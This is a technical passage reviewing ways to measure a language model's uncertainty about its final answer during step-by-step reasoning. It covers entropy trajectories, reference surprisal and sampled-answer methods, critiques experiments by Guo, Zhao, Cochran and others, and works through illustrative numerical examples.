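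Grouping therefore misses factual differences mainly in methods based on sentence encoders, while the original form of semantic entropy is more likely to split answers that agree. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to put correct answers to a question close together and incorrect ones further away. It improved existing methods in 120 of 126 comparisons, and the best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. Another model labelled the training answers as correct or incorrect, so this improvement depends on labels, although the encoder needs none after training. Converting short numerical answers to a standard form and comparing their values avoids the problem.

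### Answering now or reasoning further

Teacher forcing and sampling also differ in how much reasoning they allow. After a cue such as "The final answer is", teacher forcing measures the model's prediction if it must answer now. Free sampling usually lets the model continue its reasoning first. The two probabilities of an answer y are:

answering now: P(y | C, cue)

reasoning further: Σ P(r | C) P(y | C, r), summing over every possible continuation r of the reasoning

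Suppose a model has just found a good plan but hasn't done the calculation. If it must answer now, it might be split equally between two guesses, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it can finish, it might reach one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, with an entropy of 0.20 nats. Both values are correct, but the first describes the model's immediate answer and the second describes its answer after further reasoning. Further reasoning can also raise the entropy, by leading a model to doubt an answer it would have given immediately.

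In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models growing portions of another model's reasoning, then either made them answer immediately or let them continue the reasoning. On AIME, a set of competition problems with whole-number answers, 94.5% of the first correct immediate answers came when the portion they were given had stated the answer. When the models could continue, 88.1% of the first correct answers came before that point.

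A measurement that forces an immediate answer may therefore mostly detect when the answer appears in the text, at least for problems like these. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, however, 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the reasoning stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' prior knowledge. The models were weaker than the one whose reasoning they read, so the percentages may differ for a model continuing its own reasoning.

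The choice of measure can also change which reasoning steps seem important. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) interrupted a reasoning model after each sentence and made it answer 100 times. They also let it continue reasoning 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. Calculations changed the results most when the model answered immediately, but planning sentences and expressions of doubt had the largest effects when it kept reasoning. A plan may determine which calculation comes later without improving the model's immediate guess. The main analyses used only 20 chains of reasoning from one model, but the same explanation applies to answer-span entropy, which an essential early step can leave unchanged.

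Token probabilities and sampled answers can each measure either the model's immediate answer or its answer after further reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, sampled immediate answers by adding a cue and letting the model write only the answer. To allow for further reasoning when measuring reference surprisal, the researcher samples several continuations of the reasoning, feeds in the reference after each and averages its probabilities before taking the logarithm. If the probabilities after two continuations are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the surprisal is 0.69 nats. Averaging the two surprisals instead would give 1.20 nats, which is too high.

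The number of continuations can change the estimate a lot. For the Llama model that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained with the probability reward, the estimated surprisal on mathematics problems fell from 1.97 nats per token with one chain of reasoning per question to 1.32 with 32 chains.

### Which score to use

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How concentrated are the model's predictions along a known answer? | Answer-span entropy |
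| Does this reasoning make the correct answer more likely? | Reference surprisal before and after it, including other accepted wordings |
| Would the model reach the same short answer if it finished the problem again? | Sampled-answer entropy, after converting answers to a standard form |
| Would it give the same answer in different words? | Semantic entropy, with a check of the grouping |
| Which reward suits long reference answers? | Log probability, while monitoring the length of the reasoning |

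When a reference answer and the full logits are available, the same forward pass provides both answer-span entropy and reference surprisal, so there is little reason to choose between them. Low entropy with high surprisal means that the model is confident in something other than the reference, which may be a wrong answer or just another way of writing the right one. The top few tokens at each position will often show which. If they don't, sampling 10 or 20 complete answers usually will.

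## Measuring entropy after each step of reasoning

A single entropy value describes the model's uncertainty at one point in its reasoning. Repeating the measurement after every step gives an entropy trajectory, which shows where in the reasoning the uncertainty fell. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the chain of reasoning into K steps.
2. Build K + 1 contexts. The first contains only the question, the second adds step 1, and the last contains the whole chain.
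3. End each context with the same cue, append the same reference answer and compute the answer-span entropy.
4. Plot the K + 1 values in order. The drop between two neighbouring values is the information gain of the step between them, and it can be negative.

Guo prints a solution by Qwen2.5-32B to the problem about multiples of 45, whose answer is 1/11. The solution has five numbered steps. With invented entropies, its trajectory might look like this:

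| Last step in the context | Entropy (nats) | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | 0.90 | |
| 1. Finds that the largest multiple is 990 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2. Counts 22 multiples | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3. Lists 45 and 90 as the two-digit ones | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 4. Counts two of them | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 5. Calculates 2/22 = 1/11 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Entropy drops most at step 5, but that step states the answer, so the model only has to copy it. It helps to mark on the plot the first step that states the answer and to report the drop before that step separately.

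The rule for splitting the chain also affects the result. Cochran, in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, told models to put each step on its own line, but the software split solutions at blank lines. Mistral-7B followed the instruction without adding blank lines, so the software counted two steps in a typical solution instead of eight, and 14% of the model's solutions to school mathematics problems had too few steps to use. Qwen2.5-7B usually added blank lines, and the study lost fewer than 2% of that model's solutions. A difference between two models' trajectories can therefore come from their formatting.

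Length limits cause a similar problem. Cochran's limit of 600 tokens cut off 36% of Qwen's solutions to the harder problems. A solution that is cut off never reaches its answer, so its trajectory tends to end at a high entropy. Papers should report how many solutions hit the limit, because the entropies alone don't show it.

### Guo's experiment

Guo used 4,986 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems in seven subjects. Each problem comes with a worked human solution. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B also wrote solutions, and Qwen3-8B scored their solutions and the human ones. The table gives Qwen2.5-32B's results. The last column can be calculated from the first two.

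| Subject | Problems | Accuracy | Average steps | Wrong solutions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1,185 | 0.95 | 10 | 59 |
| Prealgebra | 864 | 0.92 | 9 | 69 |
| Number theory | 540 | 0.84 | 10 | 86 |
| Counting and probability | 469 | 0.81 | 9 | 89 |
| Geometry | 479 | 0.67 | 10 | 158 |
| Intermediate algebra | 903 | 0.63 | 11 | 334 |
| Precalculus | 546 | 0.63 | 10 | 202 |

The chains had different numbers of steps, so Guo resampled every trajectory in a subject to the same number of points. Guo interpolated with cubic splines (smooth curves through the measured values), or with straight lines for chains of three steps or fewer, and then averaged the correct and incorrect chains separately.

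In all seven subjects, average entropy fell faster on correct chains than on incorrect ones and stayed lower. Entropy on incorrect chains usually stayed flat or rose in subjects with lower accuracy, but sometimes fell in those with higher accuracy. The trends for GPT-4o were similar, although its entropy dropped sooner and then levelled off. Incorrect chains were also longer on average.

On human solutions, entropy fell sharply in the first few steps and then levelled off. Guo suggests that people narrow down the possible answers early, while language models do so gradually. A simpler explanation is that human steps are larger. The human solutions had four to eight steps on average, compared with nine to eleven for Qwen's. In the printed example, the human solution lists the multiples and counts all 22 in one step, while Qwen takes two.

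Guo proposes using the pattern to choose among several attempts at a problem, by discarding those whose entropy doesn't fall and ranking the rest by how steeply it falls. The paper doesn't test this rule. As defined, the rule also needs the correct answer, which could be used to check the attempts directly.

### What the averaged curves leave out

The evidence consists of averaged curves, with no AUROC, confidence intervals or significance tests. Two averages can be far apart even when most chains look alike. Suppose correct chains end with an average entropy of 0.2 nats. Four out of five incorrect chains have the same distribution of values, and the fifth ends at 1.2. The average for incorrect chains is then 0.4 nats, twice as high, but the AUROC is only 0.6. The curve for incorrect algebra solutions also averages only about 59 chains, so a few unusual ones could change its shape.

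The two groups also contain different problems. The problems that Qwen2.5-32B got wrong are probably harder, and their answers may be longer or have more possible notations, which affects entropy regardless of the reasoning. Guo's plots allow a partial check because they show the human solutions to each group separately. If entropy is also higher on the human solutions to the problems that the model got wrong, the problems themselves explain part of the gap. Guo doesn't report the size of that difference. A better design would collect several attempts at each problem and compare the correct ones with the incorrect ones.

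Cubic splines can also add features that aren't in the data. Suppose a chain has measured entropies of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0.1 and 0.1 nats. A natural cubic spline, one common type, reaches 1.31 halfway between the second and third points, although both measurements are 1.2. Halfway between the last two points it gives −0.04, which is impossible for an entropy. Averaging many chains hides most of these errors, but joining the points with straight lines avoids them.

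### The cross-entropy comparison

Guo also plotted cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the reference tokens, for Qwen2.5-32B's solutions. It tended to level off as the reasoning went on and didn't consistently separate correct chains from incorrect ones. It was often lower on the incorrect chains, meaning the scoring model gave the right answer a higher probability after reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Guo concludes that confidence is only weakly linked to correctness.

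Guo found that entropy separates correct chains from incorrect ones better than cross-entropy does, which is the opposite of what one would expect. A correct chain normally ends by stating the reference answer, and an incorrect chain ends by stating something else. If the scoring model follows the text, it might give the reference a probability of 0.95 after the correct chain and 0.01 after the incorrect one. For a one-token answer, the surprisals would be 0.05 and 4.61 nats, while the entropy could be equally low in both cases.

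The missing cue is one possible reason. If the model predicts another sentence of reasoning, the first answer token will have high surprisal after correct and incorrect chains alike, which could hide the difference between them. Averaging may also contribute, because surprisal has no upper limit and a few chains with extreme values can dominate a mean curve. Entropy can't exceed about 12 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Repeating the comparison with a cue and with medians instead of means would test both explanations. Until then, the result is weak grounds for preferring entropy to surprisal.

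### When the forced answer contradicts the chain

Forcing the reference answer could produce part of the gap in entropy. After an incorrect chain, the correct answer contradicts the reasoning before it. Every answer token after the first then follows a beginning to which the model gave low probability, so its predictions for those tokens may have high entropy. This explanation is an inference from how the measure works, and Guo didn't test it.

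Suppose an incorrect chain of reasoning counts three two-digit multiples of 45 instead of two and concludes that the probability is 3/22. The scoring model assigns a high probability to "3", but the researcher supplies "1", the start of the reference answer. The model then has to predict the rest of an answer that nothing in the text supports. The entropies below are invented.

| Chain and forced answer | First token | Second token | Third token | Mean (nats) |
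|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chain, 1/11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Incorrect chain, 1/11 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.82 |
| Incorrect chain, 3/22 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The last row shows that the model is almost as certain after the incorrect chain as after the correct one. Nearly all of the gap between 0.04 and 0.82 comes from forcing an answer that contradicts the chain. The contradiction would also grow as the steps point more clearly to the wrong answer, so entropy could stay flat or rise, as it did on Guo's incorrect chains.

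The cross-entropy result is some evidence against this explanation. Contradicted answers should have high surprisal, but Guo found no consistent difference in surprisal. Either contradiction had little effect, or something else, such as the missing cue, distorted both curves.

Two changes to the experiment would settle the question. The first is to use only one-token answers, which have no forced beginning. With longer answers, a researcher who saved the entropy of every token can get the same information by plotting only the first. The second change is to force the answer each chain actually reached. If correct chains still show a larger fall in entropy, contradiction can't be the whole explanation.

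In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to both. They used multiple-choice questions, cut the reasoning after each step, added a short prompt for the answer and read the probability of each option as the next token. They then tested how well several summaries of these probabilities predicted whether the answer was correct. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about academic subjects (MMLU), common sense (CommonsenseQA), reading comprehension (Belebele) and school science (ARC-Challenge).

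| Score | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Belebele | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's output | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Gap between the top two options, averaged over steps | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Probability of the chain's own answer, averaged over steps | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| The same, with more weight on later steps | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The second row matters most here. Like entropy, the gap between the top two options measures how concentrated the prediction is, regardless of which option is right. The gap separated correct chains from incorrect ones fairly well with no forced beginning, so a difference can appear without contradiction. However, these scores average certainty over all the steps, so a model that was sure of an easy question from the start would score highly without any fall in uncertainty. The experiment therefore doesn't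 confirm that a falling trajectory is what matters.

Wang and colleagues used one-token entropy to decide when to stop reasoning early. It levelled off at about the same point as accuracy, measured over 128 trial answers, and often early in the reasoning. This method again involves no forced answer. It shows when further reasoning stops helping on a question, not which chains are correct.

### Related measurements

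No one seems to have published a replication of Guo's teacher-forced experiment as of December 2026. Several studies report similar patterns, but they measure other quantities:

- Jiang and colleagues plotted the entropy of the reasoning tokens themselves. On one competition problem, the running average fell steadily in a correct attempt and stayed high in an incorrect attempt by the same model. Averages over 16 attempts per problem also fell more sharply for correct reasoning. Comparing two attempts at one problem removes differences in difficulty, although a single pair is only an illustration.
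- *InfoDensity* (2026) likewise averages the entropy of the tokens within each reasoning step, and uses the change from one step to the next as a measure of the step's quality.
- *Think or Not?* found that the information gained per step shrinks in longer chains, especially those that end in a wrong answer. This fits Guo's finding that incorrect chains are longer and flatter.
- Li, Gao and colleagues, in *Think Better, Not Longer*, measured how much each reasoning token raises the log probability of the correct answer, and used the result to train models to reason more concisely. This is closer to Guo's cross-entropy curve than to the entropy curve.

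Entropy within the reasoning is a poor substitute for entropy of the answer, because a model can have low entropy over its next sentence and still have high entropy over the answer.

### Trajectories from sampled answers

In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao built entropy trajectories by sampling five answers after each reasoning step instead of forcing a reference answer. The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

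Zhao called a chain monotone if its entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. Of the 221 monotone chains, 68.8% were correct, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The gap was 21.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 34.3). Accuracy fell as the number of rises increased, to 50.8% for chains with one rise and 28.6% for chains with two or more.

The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict whether a chain was correct. Its rank correlation with correctness was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Incorrect chains had a slightly larger average drop than correct ones, 0.68 nats compared with 0.59. According to Zhao, this is because a chain can converge quickly on a wrong answer.

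The definition of monotone suggests another reason. A chain counts as monotone if its entropy stays at zero throughout, as it would on a problem so easy that all five samples agree from the start. Such a chain is very likely to be correct even though its total drop is zero. On easy problems, then, the monotone label partly reflects certainty from the start, and the size of the drop would be a poor guide to correctness.

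Zhao also compared the scores by having the model answer only the questions with the best scores. Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it is better.

| Score | Area under the curve | Accuracy on the best 73.7% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter chains first | 0.310 | 65.6 |
| Monotone chains first | 0.311 | 68.8 |
| Lowest final entropy first | 0.313 | 65.2 |
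| Random order | 0.398 | 62.9 |
| Largest drop first | 0.408 | 62.4 |

Measured by area, sorting the chains by length did as well as checking their shape, and it requires no sampling. Selecting the monotone chains did better than sorting by length at 73.7% coverage, but exactly that share of chains were monotone, so the comparison favours shape. Shape still predicted correctness after Zhao adjusted for the number of steps, so it is not just another measure of length. Agreement among three complete solutions did better than either length or shape, with 70.6% accuracy at the same coverage, and used fewer tokens than checking shape.

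### The pilot's low accuracy

Zhao then ran the method on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. On GSM8K, 93.2% of monotone chains were correct, compared with 81.7% of the others. On MATH-500, 63.7% of monotone chains were correct, compared with 30.4% of the others, although only 27% of chains were monotone. With Mistral-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, the gap in accuracy between monotone and other chains was 34.7 points.

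Overall accuracy on GSM8K was 63% in the 300-problem pilot but about 89.5% in the full run, with the same model. Chance can't explain this difference. The full run had about 138 wrong answers among all 1,319 test problems, so a random sample of 300 should have had about 31, but the pilot, which drew its problems from the same test set, had 111.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. Three more runs of 300 problems with other random seeds were more accurate than the pilot, and Cochran's reproduction reached 84.6% with the same model, so the pilot is the outlier. Majority voting over five solutions raised accuracy on the pilot problems only to 65.3%, so occasional mistakes in single solutions weren't the cause. The prompt format could be responsible, since Zhao found that using plain text without the chat template lowered accuracy from about 63% to 38%. Faulty answer extraction could be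 too, since the software looked for a number at the end of each completion and would have marked a correct solution wrong if it picked up the wrong number. No one can tell which it was without the code.

The pilot's gap of 21.9 points is a poor estimate of the effect on GSM8K, because the three other seeds gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, the full run gave 11.5, and Cochran found 9.6. A gap of about 10 points is more realistic for this model. The finding that the size of the drop doesn't matter is less well supported, because Zhao tested it only in the pilot.

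### Calibration at later steps

Zhao also reports that the calibration error of token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The method makes it doubtful that this rise means the model becomes more overconfident as it reasons.

Zhao averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each step, added 1.5 and converted the result to a confidence between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. A log probability is never above zero, so the confidence can't exceed 0.818. At the first step, every problem had a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, so all the problems fall into a single bin and the calibration error is the gap between the average confidence of about 0.81 and the overall accuracy of 0.63.

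Confidence stayed nearly constant at later steps, so an error of 0.312 implies an accuracy of about 0.50. All 300 problems contribute to the error at the first step, but at most 42 have chains long enough to contribute at the eighth, and longer chains are more often wrong. This change in the set of problems could explain the entire rise in error, even if calibration on each problem stayed the same. Measuring the error at every step using only the chains that reach the eighth would remove this effect.

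### Shape, size and end point

Cochran preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan, then repeated the sampled-answer experiment on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 sets with four models. The table covers the three ordinary instruction-tuned models. The first column of numbers gives the accuracy gap between monotone and other chains, and the second gives the rank correlation between the total drop and correctness. The last three columns each give the AUROC of a different score.

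| Model and test | Gap (points) | Correlation of drop | Monotone or not | Number of rises | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 9.6 | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 20.7 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 21.9 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 27.5 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
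| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 21.9 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Monotone chains were more accurate in every row, so Zhao's main finding holds. The size of the entropy drop did not help predict correctness for Qwen on GSM8K, as in the pilot, but it clearly did on the harder problems. This gives Guo's result some independent support. MATH-500 comes from the dataset that Guo used, and larger drops again went with correct answers, although this measurement did not use a teacher-forced reference answer.

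Final entropy had a higher AUROC than the monotone label in all six rows, and than the number of rises in five. The monotone label is at a disadvantage in any ranking because it has only two values, but the number of rises has several and usually had a lower AUROC than final entropy too. For predicting correctness, final entropy may matter more than how entropy changed along the way.

Part of that advantage comes from how Cochran scored the chains. Cochran counted a chain as correct if most of the last five samples were right, and calculated the final entropy from the same five samples. Judging correctness by the original chain's answer instead lowered the AUROC of final entropy from 0.77 to 0.70 on 100 of Qwen's MATH-500 problems, still above the 0.66 for the number of rises. Cut-off solutions don't explain the result for the size of the drop, because raising the token limit until only 3.2%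 of solutions were cut off made the correlation stronger.

The monotone label was of limited use for the fourth model, a DeepSeek model trained for long reasoning, because only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K chains were monotone. This is partly because entropy has more chances to rise in longer chains. The number of rises still predicted correctness.

Stopping bad reasoning early looks less promising. In the pilot, the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap. In Cochran's runs with the same model, they recovered 50% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. Much of the useful information therefore came from later steps, when stopping would save less computation.

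### Different histories with the same entropies

An entropy trajectory doesn't show which answers the model favoured. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb et al., 2026) proves that two different histories of answer probabilities can have the same entropy at every step. In the proof, one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 throughout, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both models have an entropy of 0.325 nats at every step, but they favour opposite answers.

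The same thing can happen when the probabilities change. Suppose the possible answers are 12 and 18, and 18 is correct:

| | Before reasoning | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A: probabilities of 12 and 18 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Chain B: probabilities of 12 and 18 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Entropy in both chains (nats) | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.325 |

In both chains, the model doubts its wrong answer, but it returns to that answer in chain A and moves to the right one in chain B. Entropy rises in both, so Zhao's rule would treat them alike and penalize chain B for useful doubt.

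Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore record the whole distribution over final answers at each point. They measure movement with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Each step in the example moves the distribution by 0.4, so both paths have a length of 0.8. The distance from start to finish is 0 for chain A and 0.8 for chain B. Dividing this distance by the path length gives a directness of 0 for A and 1 for B.

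They also classify chains by when the correct answer leads. Chain B is a "rescue", because the correct answer starts behind and finishes ahead. Chain A is a "failed rescue", because the correct answer draws level (which counts as leading) and then falls back. In other incorrect chains, the correct answer never leads, or leads at the start and then falls behind. These failures call for different remedies, since stopping earlier could help only if the correct answer led at some point.

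To see how often this happens, the researchers tested 16 models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. They compared chains from different models on the same question and picked out pairs with similar entropy trajectories. The two chains in a pair could still differ in which answer was most probable, whether that answer was correct, and how the chain succeeded or failed. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each distribution came from only 16 samples, and the order of two answers with similar probabilities can easily change.

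The method takes a lot of compute. The researchers sampled 16 continuations after every 16 tokens of reasoning, or 416 continuations for a 400-token chain. They do not settle whether the extra detail improves the prediction of errors.

Making the model stop reasoning and answer after each step takes less compute. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this by adding the end-of-thinking marker and an answer cue, then sampling an answer. This gives a list such as 12, 12, 18, 18, which shows when the answer changed but not how close the alternatives were in probability. For one-token answers, sampling is unnecessary because saving the probabilities of the top few tokens at each step is enough to distinguish chain A from chain B.

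## Checking whether falling entropy means a more probable correct answer

Entropy can fall because a model is becoming certain of a wrong answer. In the pilot for *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, it fell slightly further on incorrect chains than on correct ones. Some training methods still treat falling entropy as progress. Jiang and colleagues, for example, call entropy drops a "reliable indicator" of reasoning quality and base a reward on them. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (April 2026, revised that October), Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define the condition under which falling entropy means the correct answer is becoming more probable, and compare sixteen models against it.

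### Entropy can fall while the correct answer loses ground

Their counterexample has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5. A reasoning step then moves the probability of the correct answer to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance.

| | Before the step | If the step helps | If the step harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
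| Change in log probability (nats) | | +0.588 | −1.609 |

Entropy falls either way, but the log probability of the correct answer falls by 0.51 nats on average, while its probability stays at 0.5 on average. The two averages differ because the logarithm decreases more when the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1 than it increases when the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A plot of entropy alone would look like steady progress, even though the step only shifted probability towards one of the answers at random.

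The average probability stays constant in more than this example. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) prove in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that the probability of a chain ending in the correct answer doesn't change on average from one step to the next, as long as the way of continuing stays the same. This is because the probability before a step already averages over everything the model might write next. The log probability can therefore only stay level or fall on average, since the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The result covers answers sampled after further reasoning, but an answer forced immediately can improve on average as the model reasons.

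Looking only at successful chains hides this. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that among chains that end correctly, the average probability of the correct answer never falls from one step to the next. In the counterexample, 90% of the chains that end correctly took the helpful step, so their average probability after the step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For the chains that end incorrectly, it is 0.18. A plot of the successful chains would show the probability of the correct answer rising from 0.5 to 0.82 while entropy fell, even though the step was equally likely to raise or lower that probability.

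*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports curves of this kind for a small distilled DeepSeek model. The chance of finishing correctly typically climbed towards 1 on successful chains and stayed low and erratic on the others. Some difference like this would appear with any model, so showing that falling entropy favours the correct answer requires evidence from all the chains together.

### The assumption in words and symbols

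The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is that reasoning steps that lower entropy also make the correct answer more probable on average. Let Hₖ be the entropy over final answers after step k, and pₖ the total probability of all valid answers. The drop in entropy and the gain for the correct answer are:

dₖ = Hₖ₋₁ − Hₖ

gₖ = ln pₖ − ln pₖ₋₁

The assumption is then:

E[gₖ | dₖ > 0] > 0

E is an average over steps that lower entropy. The assumption can hold even if some of these steps make the correct answer less probable, as long as the others outweigh them. In the counterexample, every step lowers entropy but the average gain is −0.51, so the assumption fails.

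If the probabilities come from sampled continuations, the correct answer's log-probability can't rise on average over all steps. A model whose steps all lower entropy therefore can't show an average gain when entropy falls. For other models, an average gain on the steps that lower entropy must be offset by losses on the steps that raise it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the leading one a probability of 0.7. A step then moves that probability to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. Entropy starts at 0.611 nats and falls to 0.325 if the probability becomes 0.9, or rises to 0.693 if it becomes 0.5. When entropy falls, the correct answer's log-probability changes by 0.251 nats if the leading answer is correct and by −1.099 if the other one is. Over many such questions, the average change when entropy falls is positive only if the leading answer is correct on more than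 81% of them.

With two possible answers, then, whether the assumption holds depends largely on how often the model already favours the correct one. With more answers, a step can also lower entropy by ruling out a wrong one, which makes the correct answer more probable even when the model favours another. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes belief entrenchment, in which a model's updates systematically reinforce its existing view regardless of the evidence. Entropy would then tend to fall whether or not that view was correct.

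### What training does and doesn't guarantee

Next-token training rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not the text is correct. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that if the start of a solution carries information about its answer in the training data, then a model that matches the data closely enough will produce reasoning whose start carries information about the model's own answer. But that answer may be wrong. A model trained on many solutions with the same mistake could learn reasoning that makes the mistaken answer steadily more predictable.

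Fine-tuning on worked solutions that end in correct answers teaches the model to write steps after which the correct answer is likely. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers should strengthen this effect, since it makes successful reasoning chains more common. This argument is plausible but unproven, and the paper doesn't derive the assumption from any training method.

### Sixteen models on four datasets

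The experiment used questions from GSM8K, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science questions), and the algebra problems in MATH. Each model wrote one chain per question. At regular intervals along the chain, the researchers sampled 16 continuations at temperature 0.7. They used the final answers to estimate the entropy and the correct answer's surprisal, then calculated the correlation between the two along the chain. The correlation is positive if entropy and surprisal tend to fall together and negative if one tends to fall while the other rises.

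Two chains with the same entropies can have opposite correlations. In this invented example, there are again only two possible answers:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in both chains (nats) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.325 | |
| Surprisal, chain moving to the correct answer | 0.693 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.92 |
| Surprisal, chain moving to the wrong answer | 0.693 | 1.204 | 2.303 | −0.99 |

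The researchers averaged this alignment correlation over the questions in each dataset. Six of the models came in both a base version and an instruction-tuned version:

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
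| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Across all four datasets, the tuned version had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on SVAMP, where the two were nearly equal. Larger models tended to have higher correlations than smaller ones in the same family.

On GSM8K, both Qwen base models had higher correlations than the tuned Gemma-2-9B, which doesn't fit the idea that alignment requires tuning. One possible reason is that their original training text already contained many worked solutions. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen2.5's training as focused on reasoning data. The content of a model's training data may therefore matter more than whether it is labeled an instruct model.

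The paper also concludes that models optimised for reasoning had the strongest alignment, but its results don't support this. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model scored 0.80 on GSM8K, below the tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which also did better on the other three datasets. The paper labels the DeepSeek model as supervised fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning, which is imprecise. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning existing ones on 800,000 examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) confirms that these smaller models learned from R1's outputs without direct reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning adds.

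### The distilled DeepSeek model on MATH

On MATH, the distilled DeepSeek model had the lowest correlation, at −0.77. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute weak results on this dataset to problems that are too hard for the models. That may explain the results for the small Llama and Gemma models, but the DeepSeek model is good at mathematics. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter version solved 77.5% of a sample of the harder MATH-500 problems with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

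A more likely cause is the 600-token limit on each generated text, though this is an untested inference. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the model used about 3,000 tokens per problem. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a version of the same model solved 2.4% of MATH500 problems at 1,024 tokens and 55.4% at about 3,460. With 600 tokens, many continuations would stop before reaching an answer.

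The experiment grouped all outputs with no readable answer into one category, which could turn the correlation negative. Suppose all 16 continuations from an early point reach the token limit before answering. They all fall into that category, so the entropy is zero. If eight continuations from a later point give the correct answer and the other eight still reach the limit, the entropy rises to 0.693 nats even though the correct answer has become much more probable. Algebra problems may need less reasoning than the harder MATH-500 problems, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Repeating the test with a limit of several thousand tokens would show how large it is.

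### Fine-tuning and shuffled reasoning

Comparing finished models doesn't show which part of their training made the difference. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on the worked solutions in GSM8K's training set and measured the alignment correlation every 25 steps. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The correlation was negative early in training, then rose and stayed positive.

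This is the best evidence in the paper that training on correct solutions causes alignment. But the training also taught the model to put its answer in a fixed format and then stop, which would reduce the number of unreadable answers. Fine-tuning a second copy on solutions with the same format but wrong answers would separate the two effects. If the second copy's correlation rose just as much, correct solutions would not be the cause.

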